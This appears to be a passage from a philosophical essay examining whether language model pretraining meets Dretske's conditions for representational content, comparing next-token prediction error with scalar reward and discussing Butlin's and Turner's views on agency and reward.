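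Blocking also occurs in animals without large brains. Lockery and Stich list it among the complex procedures in which the sea slug *Aplysia* or its close relatives perform well. If blocking were a reason to deny that a link forms because of what a state indicates, it would count against Dretske's own examples. But the credit clause concerns why a particular link grew, and a link can grow because C indicated F even if other indicators of F were available but came too late. If two identical indicators start together, both links grow and each unit contributes part of the output.

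Blocking complicates the question of which condition a unit was recruited for. Suppose the noun nearest the verb matches the subject in number in 90% of sentences with singular subjects and 90% of sentences with plural subjects. A unit that perfectly detects plural nearest nouns then has the same activity, sentence for sentence, as an unreliable detector of plural subjects that errs exactly when the nearest noun and the subject differ in number. The training rule treats the two units alike because it uses only the unit's activity and the error.

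If a perfect detector of plural subjects appears after the nearest-noun unit has settled, the detector's link to "are" at first grows by an average of 0.089, compared with 0.24 if it had come first. About 0.037 of the 0.089 comes from sentences like the one about the keys, where the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. These are only a tenth of the sentences with plural subjects, but they supply over two-fifths of the growth because the model still makes large errors on them. As the new link grows, errors on sentences where the nearest noun and the subject differ in number also begin to weaken the nearest-noun unit's link. The network's reliance shifts to the detector because only the detector indicates whether the subject is plural in those sentences.

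The new unit is active for plural subjects of every kind, and easy sentences also strengthened its link, though less than misleading ones did. This answers a possible objection that, because misleading sentences strengthened the link most, the unit was recruited to indicate something narrower, such as a plural subject in a misleading sentence. The noxious monarchs raise the same puzzle, since there too the cases that mattered most are a subset of those in which the indicator is active, and the same reply worked for the rat.

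### Butlin's argument from an image classifier

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues for a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He draws three conditions from Dretske's work:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of a certain type when it is in R-states.
3. This learning happens in part because R-states correlate with E.

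Butlin's test case is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives an image and gives each category a probability. The program then provides the correct label and adjusts the weights by backpropagation. After some training, a pattern of activity may correlate with images of pandas and cause the network to give a high probability to "panda". Butlin argues that the pattern comes to have this effect because it correlates with pandas, so training tends to preserve the weights through which it causes "panda" outputs. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions.

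Butlin presents this as a problem for Dretske because the conditions are supposed to explain what makes something an agent, and AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Whether or not AlexNet is an agent, the argument bears on content, because on Dretske's theory a state that meets these conditions also represents the feature it correlates with.

The argument carries over to language models easily. Butlin describes their pretraining as "very like" supervised learning, the kind of training AlexNet had, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input. The next word in the text serves as the label, so no one has to label the data. We can replace the panda pattern with a unit that detects plural subjects, and the label "panda" with the token "are". The covariance then supports the step Butlin states briefly, from the fact that a state correlates with a feature to the claim that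 its links survive because of that correlation.

However, his three conditions are weaker than the reinforcement condition because none of them concerns the consequences of the output. Pavlov's dog meets all three but fails the contingency clause, and the same could be true of AlexNet.

Dretske was reluctant to draw such conclusions about machines. Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that intelligence has to be a product of learning and that nothing artificial can be. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial networks. The argument works well against a machine whose maker wired every indicator to its effect, like the thermostat. It is hard to see how it applies to a pretrained language model, in which a particular unit raises the probability of "are" because of the text the network was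 trained on, not because an engineer decided that it should.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply in the same journal, disputed the argument even for machines with more built in. It distinguishes between a system acquiring a state that represents and a state acquiring the property of representing. A machine might have certain states from the start that begin to represent only later. If so, its makers could load it with states that are "destined" to acquire particular contents.

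Another of Dretske's remarks might seem to count against language models. His essay *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, quoted on the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course page *Tuesday 2/19*, compares a theory of the mind to a recipe. A recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient does not tell us what candy is, and a recipe for thought likewise may not include anyone's interpretations, whether the thinker's own or other people's. Pretraining uses text that people wrote to express their thoughts, so the recipe for a language model may seem to include thought.

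I don't think this is right about the explanation, because the training rule uses only the identity of the next token and the activity of the units. People's thoughts explain why the corpus contains the tokens it does, much as an experimenter's plans explain why the food comes when the light is on. The explanation of why C came to cause M doesn't require anyone to interpret C in either case.

### Indicators that training builds

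The rat's C indicated F before training, so learning only had to connect it to M. A language model starts with random weights, so no unit reliably detects plural subjects at first. Backpropagation changes the links into a unit as well as the links out of it, so training produces the indicator along with its effects. A critic could say that this reverses Dretske's explanation, in which C causes M because it indicates F. In the network, C may come to indicate F because it causes M.

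The reversal does occur, because a unit's starting link to an output can help to explain what the unit comes to indicate. Suppose a unit begins, by chance, with a weak positive link to "are" and no link to "is". When the subject of a sentence is plural, the error that comes back to the unit is negative, so the program makes the unit more active in such sentences. When the subject is singular, the error is positive and the program makes the unit less active. After many sentences, the unit detects plural subjects. If the starting link had been negative, the same process would have pushed the unit towards detecting singular subjects.

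But the link starts weak, and its growth needs explaining. Suppose the unit is at first active for 55% of plural subjects and 45% of singular ones. By the formula above, its link to "are" changes by an average of 0.24 × 0.1, or 0.024. As the link grows, larger errors are passed back to the unit and make it more selective. When it is active for 75% of plural subjects and 25% of singular ones, and the model's errors have not yet shrunk much, the average change is about 0.12. The link's growth therefore improves how well the unit indicates a plural subject. At each stage, that growth also depends on how well the unit already indicates one, which is the dependence Dretske needs.

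We can separate the two processes by imagining a programmer who takes a trained network, freezes all the weights below the last layer, erases the links from that layer to the tokens, and retrains only those links. The units in the last layer are now ready-made indicators, like the rat's visual states, and training can only recruit them. The rule for changing the links is the same as before. If recruitment in this network satisfies the credit clause, it is hard to see why the same changes would not satisfy it when other weights are changing too.

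Dretske's examples don't all involve ready-made indicators either. A child learning what a bird is has to develop a state that responds to birds. It would be strange to deny that this state has content just because it began to affect what the child said before it was fully developed.

The part of a link that arose by chance is an exception to the credit clause, like the injury that joined C to M in the rat's brain. In practice it tends not to last, because developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step. A link then fades unless the errors keep renewing it. It settles where renewal balances decay, and the renewal is proportional to the covariance between the unit's activity and the remaining error. Under these conditions, a link persists because the unit still indicates something useful, whatever first produced the link.

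It is also hard to say what learning gave a unit the function of indicating if what it indicates changes during training. The unit might at first detect that the nearest noun is plural, and later that the subject is plural. Because of weight decay, the present strength of the link depends mostly on recent errors, so the later period should probably count for more. The answer will still be vague for a unit in the middle of such a change. Nevertheless, the credit clause holds for most of what pretraining does to a link, except for accidents of the starting weights and coincidences in memorised text.

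### Whether the loss depends on both the output and the condition

The contingency clause requires that the result of M depend on whether F holds. Suppose M is giving "are" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.4, and F is the subject being plural. If the subject is plural, M reduces the loss from 0.92 to 0.11. If the subject is singular, M increases the loss from 0.51 to 2.30. The loss is therefore lowest when M and F occur together, just as food depends on both the press and the light.

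This assumes that the loss is what follows from M. If we take the next token to be what follows, the clause fails, because the word "are" comes after a plural subject whatever probability the model gave it. The model would then be like Pavlov's dog, which got food whether or not it salivated.

The loss is the better choice, because the change to the network depends on the model's output as well as on the text. If the model had already given "are" a probability of 1, the same token would have produced no change. Someone might reply that the dog's case would then qualify too. On Rescorla and Wagner's model, the change in the dog also depends on the difference between the meat it gets and what it already expects, so the effects of the dog's expectation depend on whether the meat comes.

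But the M that learning explains in the dog is salivation, which does not affect this difference. The dog could expect the meat without salivating and learn just as much. In the language model, the error is calculated from the output that C comes to control. So the loss satisfies the contingency clause for the probability the model gives to "are", whereas neither the meat nor the dog's surprise satisfies it for salivation.

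## How prediction error differs from a scalar reward

A rat's food reward and a model's next-token loss both depend on what the system did and on which condition held. But the rat can learn from a pellet only that pressing the lever worked, whereas next-token training also supplies the token the model should have predicted.

The loss and a reward are both single numbers, but the training program has different information alongside each. In pretraining, it has the real next token, so it can calculate how a different probability for any token would have changed the loss. In reinforcement learning, a system tries an output and gets a score for it, and it has to try other outputs to find out their scores. One of Butlin's examples is a network that learned to play Atari games with changes in the game score as its reward. A move may leave the score unchanged and still be necessary for reaching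 the part of the game where most of the points are, so the immediate reward doesn't identify such a move.

### Frequency and information

Prediction error is also more frequent than a scalar reward. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a set-up in which pretraining has a loss at every position of the output, while the reinforcement learning that follows gives one reward of 0 or 1 for the whole sequence. An output of 500 tokens would therefore get 500 losses in pretraining but one reward in reinforcement learning.

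Each correction also carries more information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, and one of them comes next. Learning which one supplies about 10 bits. If the model instead guesses one of the 1,000 and learns only whether the guess was right, it gets about 0.011 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. A yes-or-no reward averages at most one bit, and it reaches that only when the system succeeds half the time.

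### The same direction at a different size

In spite of these differences, the two signals have an exact mathematical relation. Let the model sample a token from its own probabilities, and let the reward be 1 if this is the real next token y and 0 if it is any other. The expected reward is then simply p(y), the probability that the guess is right. Policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that developers often use on language models, change the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. If ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to every weight, that direction is

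∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y)

by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm. The next-token loss is −log p(y), so the direction that lowers it fastest is

∇log p(y)

The two directions are the same, and the sizes differ by the factor p(y).

Take the earlier example in which three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third one comes next. The loss changes their scores in proportion to −0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. The reward changes them by the same amounts in the one trial out of five, on average, when the model samples the third token. In the other four trials the reward is 0 and nothing changes, so the expected change is a fifth as large, or −0.1, −0.06 and 0.16. If p(y) is 0.001, the loss still corrects the scores on every trial, but the reward does so only about once in 1,000 trials, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trials will not include a rewarded one.

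Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward, so that training also makes unsuccessful outputs less probable. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this reduces the noise without affecting the expected direction. If we subtract 0.2 in the example, a trial in which the model samples the first token changes the three scores by −0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. The score of the first token, which was wrong, falls, but the score of the second, which was also wrong, rises more than that of the correct third token. The reward indicates that the first token was a mistake, but not which of the others was correct.

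### What the identity shows about reward

Wu, Wang and colleagues use the identity to describe pretraining as a kind of reinforcement learning in which each token is a complete episode and the implicit reward is 1/p(y) for the real token and 0 for every other token. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from examples of good answers. They say the comparison serves "solely as a theoretical lens".

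Their caution is justified, because other researchers describe the same weight changes with quite different rewards. *GFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward, which the model receives only when it reproduces the expert's answer exactly. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes it as reinforcement learning on outputs that someone else produced, with a credit of 1 for every token. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats the credit as constant, and objects that it stays at its maximum however well the model already performs. Whether the reward is rare or constant depends on whether we imagine the tokens coming from the model or from the text.

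Whether the model or the text supplies the tokens matters for the contingency clause. If the model supplies them, the reward depends on whether its guess fits the text, and therefore on whether the subject is plural, but if the text does, the reward is always 1. The weights change in the same way under both descriptions, so we cannot use the identity to determine whether pretraining contains a reward. The better evidence for contingency is still that the loss varies with both the model's output and whether the subject is singular or plural.

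The identity is more useful for the credit clause. At any one position in a text, the loss strengthens the same internal links that a reward for matching the next token would strengthen on average. So a philosopher who accepts that such a reward would recruit C because C indicates F can't reject the loss for pushing the network in a different direction.

### Where the two signals come apart

The directions of the two updates can differ once we average over many texts, because the factor p(y) gives some texts more weight than others. Suppose the real token has a probability of 0.5 in one context and 0.001 in another. The loss raises the token's score about twice as much in the second context as in the first, while the expected change from the reward is about 250 times smaller in the second.

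This can even determine whether a state gains control. Suppose a unit is active when the subject is a collective noun such as "team", and that such subjects are followed by "are" 40% of the time in the corpus and by "is" 60% of the time. The model currently gives "are" a probability of 0.1 and "is" 0.9. Training on the loss increases the unit's link to "are" by an average of 0.3, whereas training on a reward for matching reduces it by an average of 0.018. Expected reward is highest when the model always guesses "is" after "team", but the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A unit that indicates a change in the odds can therefore gain control under the loss even if the best guess stays the same. If both signals can give states functions, they will sometimes give the same state different functions.

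Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested the weighting by multiplying the loss on each token by the model's probability for that token. This has the same expected effect as a reward for matching, but requires no sampling. They trained several models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematical problems. On five sets of problems, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 15.9% to 18.0%, while the reweighted loss raised it to 31.6%. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, ordinary fine-tuning lowered a larger model's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while the reweighted loss raised it to 8.6%.

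These models were already pretrained, so they gave many of the right tokens a high probability from the start. A network with random weights gives every token a tiny probability, so multiplying by p(y) would make nearly all of its early corrections tiny too. Wu, Wang and colleagues varied the implicit reward during pretraining in models with 1 to 20 billion weights. The resulting models predicted text about equally well, but those that spread their probabilities less widely tended to gain more from later reinforcement learning.

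### Selection and instruction

Pretraining supplies the right answer, which raises another objection, about functions. The usual account derives functions from selection. A rat makes many movements, and food preserves the one that worked. Pretraining seems to have no competing variants to select from, because the program uses the right answer to calculate a change and then makes it.

Biologists once had a similar disagreement about antibodies, and pretraining looks more like the older of their two theories. In 1940 Linus Pauling proposed that an antibody gets its shape by folding itself around an invading molecule. On the theory that replaced his in the late 1950s, the body already produces an enormous variety of antibodies, and an invader causes the cells that make a fitting one to multiply. Antibodies would fit their targets on either theory, but only the later one involves keeping a variant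 because it worked.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) accept that there is a difference but deny that it matters to content. They argue that training tends to retain weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection retains traits that improve fitness. Mutation is random, while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. But they say that in both cases an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

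The argument is brief, and a theory of function should probably explain where goals come from before relying on them. A hypothetical case gives a better reason to agree that randomness is unimportant. If mutations in frogs tended, for some chemical reason, to improve their eyesight, frogs with better eyes would still leave more descendants because they caught more flies. We would have no reason to deny that their eyes had the function of detecting flies.

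A selectionist can reply that nature would still have to try out these biased mutations, whereas the training program changes the weights without trying anything. But the program's calculation is closely related to trial and error. Imagine a program that can't do calculus. It adds a small random change ε to the weights and measures how far the loss falls. It then moves the weights along ε in proportion to the fall, or in the opposite direction if the loss rose. For small changes, the average move is

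E[ε (L(w) − L(w + ε))] ≈ −σ² ∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights and σ² for the variance of the random change to each one. Apart from its size, this is the same step that the ordinary program takes. Backpropagation finds in a single calculation the direction that a very large number of random trials would reveal. It is hard to see why a state should have content if the program reached that direction by trials and lack it if the program calculated it.

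A link is actually tried out in later predictions. The errors in those predictions renew or weaken it, so a link that lasts has survived because of its effects.

The training signal also specifies less than the objection implies. It specifies that the next token is "are", but not which internal state should produce that prediction. A unit that detects plural subjects can make "are" probable, and so can a unit that detects plural nouns just before the verb, or one that helps to reproduce a memorised sentence. In Dretske's example of a child learning what a bird is, a parent might point at an aeroplane and say "No, that's an aeroplane", or just "No". Only the first reply supplies the right answer, but surely a child who hears it can still acquire a state with the function of indicating birds.

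However, a thing doesn't have a function just because it persists due to its effects. In a well-known counterexample that Butlin repeats, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but the leak has no function. Following Shea, Butlin gives up on a single general account and counts natural selection and learning from feedback as separate sources of functions. On this view, training doesn't have to be a kind of selection to produce functions, but it must preserve features of a system because of the feedback their effects bring about. Butlin thinks that neural network training does this, and that it can give parts of a network functions without giving the whole network goals.

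### Whether a denser signal makes content more determinate

An internal state C usually indicates many conditions at once, and a more frequent training signal can help to separate them. Suppose a model gets one reward per passage, and one of its states tracks the grammatical number of either the subject or the nearest noun. The reward will usually be the same in both cases, because one verb rarely decides how well a whole passage scores. The next-token loss applies to the verb itself, so it can separate the two conditions in every sentence where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. In this case the denser signal makes the state's content more determinate.

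But extra corrections help only if the competing conditions lead to different tokens. Imagine medical notes by doctors who always write "measles" for both measles and a rarer infection that resembles it. The notes record a symptom that distinguishes the two, but the doctors ignore it, and nothing they write later corrects the mistake. A model trained on these notes will predict them best with a state that also ignores the symptom. More notes of the same kind would not change this. A reward that depended on whether patients recovered might favour a state that distinguished the diseases, even if the reward came only once per patient.

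Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that pretraining exerts "no direct pressure" on a model to represent the world. This is because training compares the model's output with text. Less frequent feedback would not change this, since a reward given once in a thousand pages for guessing one word correctly would be tied to tokens just as closely.

### Two methods that reward prediction

Two methods published in 2025 give a model a scalar reward for predicting text. Both start from pretrained models in the published experiments, although their names suggest that they replace pretraining.

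In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a language model write out some reasoning and then predict what comes next. The model produces eight responses for each context. A response receives a reward of 1 if its prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. Training raises the probability of responses that received a higher reward than the others for the same context. The researchers used text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, leaving out tokens that a small model could easily predict.

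The model had 14 billion weights and had already learned to reason about problems, but reasoning made its next-token predictions worse. Even on the easier test tokens, it was right only 3.3% of the time when it reasoned first, compared with 41.6% when it predicted directly. After the new training, it was right 45.1% of the time with reasoning. Its early failures illustrate the problem of sparse rewards. The researchers tried seven ways of wording the instructions and, depending on the wording, at least one of the eight initial responses was right in 8.5% to 19% of contexts. In the rest, all eight earned 0, so the reward did not distinguish between them. The researchers also tried denser rewards, including one that gave wrong predictions partial credit, but these worked only about as well as the simple one.

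Continued ordinary next-token training on the same text lowered the model's score on a separate set of reasoning problems from 51.2% to 10.7%, whereas reinforcement pre-training raised it to 56.3%. So the same text can change a network very differently under the two signals. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary training, because the model had already learned to write long reasoning and may have stopped doing so after training on finished solutions.

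Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the reasoning instead of the guess. The model writes some reasoning, and the program then checks what probability it gives to the real next token. The reward is

r = log p(y | context, reasoning) − log p̄(y | context)

where p̄ is the probability from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that does not reason first. If the reasoning increases the probability of the real token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is 1.39. If it reduces it to 0.05, the reward is −0.69. Training changes the probabilities of the words in the reasoning, and it does not directly raise the probability of y.

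The researchers applied this to one randomly chosen token per document. A model with 1.7 billion weights then averaged 36.0% on a group of mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same documents. Because reasoning takes a lot of computation, they also compared the methods using the same amount of computation, which allowed ordinary pretraining 35 times as much text. RLP still scored higher, with 43.4% compared with 38.0% on a slightly different average. In the researchers' own comparisons, it also did better than Dong and colleagues' method.

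RLP's reward is the amount by which reasoning reduces the next-token loss. Ordinary pretraining calculates weight changes directly from the loss, whereas RLP uses the loss only to score reasoning the model has tried. The same quantity can therefore serve as prediction error or as a scalar reward, depending on how the training procedure uses it.

Under a learning theory, both methods should count as adding a new M. Suppose C is a state that occurs partway through a multiplication in a text, and M is writing out the steps. If there really is a multiplication to finish, writing out the steps makes the next digit easier to predict, and the reward strengthens the link from C to M for that reason. Ordinary pretraining can also link C to written steps if the corpus contains steps that people wrote out, but their usefulness for predicting what follows is not why the link grows.

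It is less clear how the theory applies to states that the model already had, such as a detector of plural subjects. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding next-token predictions without any reasoning would be analogous to standard pretraining. We can get from ordinary pretraining to the method of Dong and colleagues by multiplying the loss by p(y), then replacing the weighted loss with a reward for sampled tokens, and then adding the reasoning. Suppose someone thinks that the plural detector has no content in an ordinary base model but would have it after reinforcement pre-training. The content would have to come from sampling, because multiplying by p(y) only changes how much each example counts, and a model doesn't need written reasoning to make a verb agree with its subject. Yet sampling leaves the expected changes to the weights the same. The difference is that the model produces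 a token of its own, and the reward depends on that token.

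## Whether a model in pretraining does anything that is rewarded

A model that samples a token and gets a reward for it seems to be acting, while a model that only assigns probabilities may not be. The output clause of the reinforcement condition requires the system to produce M itself, and the receptivity clause requires the consequences of M to strengthen a link because of a state of that system, such as a rat's hunger. Whether pretraining meets these clauses depends on what we count as an output and where we think the system ends.

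### What happens in a training step

The training program gives the model a whole passage at once, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", but prevents each position from using the tokens that come after it. At "cabinet", the model might give "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.3. The program uses these probabilities to calculate the loss and then discards them, without drawing a token from them. The next input is "are" because that is the next word in the passage, and it would still be "are" if the model had given "is" a probability of 0.99. Under this method, called *teacher forcing*, the prediction's only lasting effect is on the weights.

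When someone uses the finished model, the program does draw a token. If it draws "is", the model has to continue from "The keys to the cabinet is". The mistake can affect everything the model writes next, but it doesn't change the weights. So the model doesn't act until it has stopped learning, whereas in reinforcement learning on its own text, it learns from what it writes.

| Setting | Next input | Do the weights change? |
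|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The author's token | Yes |
| Ordinary use | The model's own token | No |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own text | The model's own token | Yes |

Pretraining adjusts the weights w to reduce the average loss

L(w) = E[−Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)], for texts x from the corpus

whereas reinforcement learning adjusts them to increase the average reward

J(w) = E[R(x)], for texts x from the model

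In pretraining, the weights affect the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, but not the texts used to calculate the average prediction error. In reinforcement learning, the weights determine how often each text occurs, so a token can become more probable because of what it leads to.

Suppose that at a certain point in a recipe, authors write "add" 60% of the time and "serve" 40%. After "add", any of ten ingredients is equally likely, while "serve" is always followed by "immediately". In a game, a system guesses two words and gets a point for each correct guess, but the recipe continues from its first guess, whatever the author wrote. Guessing "add" earns an average of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 points, and "serve" earns 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. A system that learned from its total score would learn to guess "serve", because this makes the next word easy to predict. Under teacher forcing, the model's prediction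 doesn't affect how hard the next word is to predict, so it does best by giving "add" a probability of 0.6 and "serve" 0.4.

### Whether a probability is an output

In teacher forcing, the program sets the model's next input, but the model still computes its output probabilities from its own activations, so an internal state can gain control over them. This differs from the case where the experimenter pushes the bar down with the rat's paw, because there the experimenter produces the movement.

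Assigning a probability may count as doing something, even if it is less clearly an act than a rat's pressing a lever. The model gives some probability to every token and never settles on one. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain also commits to neither outcome, and her announcement has no effect on the weather, but it is still something she does. If she is paid according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, her payment follows the same formula as the next-token loss, apart from its sign.

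An output also doesn't have to change the next input to count as rewarded behaviour. Shea's volunteer earns points for pressing the right key for each picture, and he sees the same pictures in the same order whichever keys he presses. His presses are still behaviour, and his points depend on them.

On Butlin's reading of Dretske, an output is an action if the system learned to produce it selectively, partly because of what an internal state indicates. The outputs of the image classifier AlexNet meet this standard, and they are probabilities, like a language model's. If meeting this standard is enough, pretraining satisfies the output clause. Butlin doesn't think it is enough for agency, and he proposes a stricter test that a model in pretraining fails.

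### Butlin's instrumental view

Butlin holds that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, at least some of its outputs depend on its inputs because of a process that includes learning. Second, this process is sensitive to *instrumental value*, the worth of an output as a means to later success. This requires that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and that the process functions to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

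He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, the network that learned to play Atari games. DQN's input is the current screen, and each move it makes helps to determine the next one. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after making move a in situation s. Training corrects this estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best move there, and γ is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards.

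Suppose one move earns 3 points at once and leads to no further points. Another earns nothing but leads to a screen where a second move earns 10 points and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at zero, and let each correction take full effect. When DQN first follows the longer route, the estimate for the opening move stays at 0, while the estimate for the final move rises to 10. The second time, the correction for the opening move is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate rises to 9. DQN now prefers this opening move to the one that earns 3 points, because of the points it can lead to.

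AlexNet could not learn this, since the label it gives one image has no effect on which image comes next. Even if the label did have an effect, AlexNet could not learn to use it, because the training method compares each output only with the correct label for the current image.

Butlin's test does not require any particular method. A system can pass with R-Max, in which it learns which situations its moves lead to and searches ahead for the most rewarding sequence, or with Monte Carlo control, in which it just records how much reward followed each move over many games. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that when a system searches ahead with a model of its environment, its behaviour "may reasonably be called action for reasons". But a robot programmed by an engineer to run through one particular maze is not an agent on Butlin's view, because it hasn't learned. Nor, in general,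 is a system that only learns which of several levers gives the most reward, because pulling a lever does not change the situation it faces next.

Like AlexNet, a language model in pretraining fails the test because its outputs don't affect its inputs, so it cannot learn to exploit such effects. Butlin adds that a model might learn to look ahead at possible continuations before assigning its probabilities. Looking ahead only to predict the next word better would not make it an agent.

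### The network that copies an agent

One could reasonably reply that a pretrained model may behave just like a system that learned from the effects of its outputs. Butlin considers this reply using the example of a network that learns by correction to copy a reinforcement learner. We could record the move that a trained DQN makes on each screen, then train a second network to give the same move. The copy also makes the opening move that earns nothing and goes on to win the 10 points. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because whether an output is an action depends on how the system came to produce it. The value of the opening move explains why DQN made it, and so why it is in the recordings. But the copy would have learned the move in the same way if it had been useless.

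If we changed the game so that the opening move no longer led to the 10 points, DQN would stop making that move with further training. The copy would keep making it as long as we trained it on the old recordings.

Language models learn from records of this kind, because people choose words for their effects. A novelist puts a key under a doormat in the first chapter so that a character can find it in the tenth. A model trained on such novels learns to predict the word "key". If someone cut the tenth chapter from every novel, training would still calculate the loss on "key" in the first chapter the same way.

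Pretraining is somewhat sensitive to later effects, however. A state that the model forms at "keys" helps it to predict "are" several tokens later, and backpropagation strengthens what produced the state partly for that reason. If we treated each position as a small system that passes information to later positions, training would preserve what each one passes on because it is useful later. Butlin could answer that this happens inside the model, while instrumental value concerns interaction with an environment. That seems right for agency, but it means that his test excludes pretraining because of where the system's boundary lies, even though training takes some account of later results.

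His verdict on finished models has also become less definite. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on his later work, in 2024 he required an agent to be capable of outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value can explain. A chatbot without further training is a borderline case, and whether it qualifies depends on how systematically it can learn from information in its context while its weights stay fixed. Chatbots trained on human ratings qualify, with the reservation that their training scores responses to single prompts rather than whole conversations. None of this makes a model an agent during pretraining.

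Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also make an agent's influence on its own future central. On their account, an agent's accessible history, repertoire and environment shape its actions, and its actions shape these factors in turn. A prediction in pretraining changes the language model's repertoire by changing its weights, but it has no effect on the text, so the model only partly fits their account of agency.

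### Content without agency

Even if a model in pretraining is not an agent, its states may still have content. Dretske ties content to action because he thinks of action as behaviour governed by thought. On his theory, when learning recruits an indicator to control an output, the indicator becomes a representation and the output becomes an action. Anyone who agrees with Butlin that AlexNet performs no actions therefore has to revise the theory, either by making the requirements for both representation and action stricter or by separating the two.

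Butlin doesn't choose, because his argument is about agency, not representation. But his account of functions makes it easier to separate the two. A heart can pump well or badly without being an agent, and he thinks training can give functions to parts of a network that has no goals. If training gave a unit the function of indicating plural subjects, the unit can be wrong even if nothing in the model pursues a goal.

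Dretske's example also supports separating them. Suppose we simplify the Skinner box so that a tube delivers sugar water into the rat's mouth when it presses the lever while the light is on. Pressing has no effect on when the light next goes on, and the rat doesn't need to do anything further to get its reward. This is like the problem of finding the best lever, and the rat could solve it without being sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs. The rat is still an agent, because it can learn sequences of actions on other occasions, but this ability played no part in recruiting C. If C represents the light in this experiment, its content does not depend on the learning process passing an instrumental test.

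There is a reason to keep Dretske's link between content and action. He thinks of beliefs as maps by which we steer, and a state can have the function of indicating something before anyone steers by it. Someone who accepts this view can say that pretraining gives a model's states content but does not make them beliefs, and that those states provide no reasons for action.

### Whether the model receives anything

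Someone might object that even if the model produces outputs, nothing rewards them. The rat gets food and the volunteer gets points, but the loss is a number inside the training program, and the model receives only tokens as input.

This is as true of most reinforcement learning as it is of pretraining. In the standard procedure that *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes, the model takes a series of actions, the program scores them, and gradient descent changes the weights so that the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score never enters the network. The essay suggests that we think of this as breeding dogs rather than teaching a dog to sit for biscuits. Someone tells 100 dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the others, without giving any of them a biscuit.

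The breeding comparison goes too far in one respect, because gradient descent changes a single network gradually and preserves much of what the network learned earlier. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who adjusts one dog's brain after each attempt, which is the kind of rewiring the receptivity clause excludes.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the word "reward" is misleading because it suggests something pleasant that the system obtains, and he proposes "cognition-updater" instead. If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press changes the robot's network so that it is more likely to pick up rubbish in similar situations, but it need not make the robot want anyone to press the button. Turner says a similar lesson applies to loss signals, which also work by changing the network.

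If Turner is right, the objection about receiving applies to more than pretraining. It would also imply that DQN, Butlin's main example of an artificial agent, gets no reward, because the game score is used to correct DQN's estimates but isn't an input to the network. Anyone who raises the objection must accept that almost no artificial network meets the receptivity clause, or explain why a reward can strengthen a link without the network receiving it.

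Turner's essay has drawn a lot of disagreement, mostly over its claim that trained systems will not come to value reward for its own sake. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. That dispute is about what a system ends up pursuing, while the comparison with pretraining depends only on Turner's claim that reward changes the network, which he says holds for any algorithm that uses reward to calculate local updates.

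One of Turner's corrections is directly relevant to recruitment. He first wrote that, in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He later withdrew this as a general claim and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The difference matters because, under the formula for a link, a unit's link to a token can grow whenever the unit is active, even if it had no influence on the output that time. This fits Dretske's account well. The rat's C did not cause its first successful presses either. Learning connected C to pressing because C was active when pressing worked.

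### Where a signal does enter the network

Some networks receive reward as an input. In algorithm distillation, a transformer's context includes the earlier observations, actions and rewards of a system that is learning a task. Butlin notes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that such a network can connect the rewards with what came before them and act differently as a result. But developers train it by having it predict the recorded actions, which is a form of correction, and they do not use the rewards to score its outputs. DQN is the opposite case, because its training uses rewards to score its outputs but the network does not receive them.

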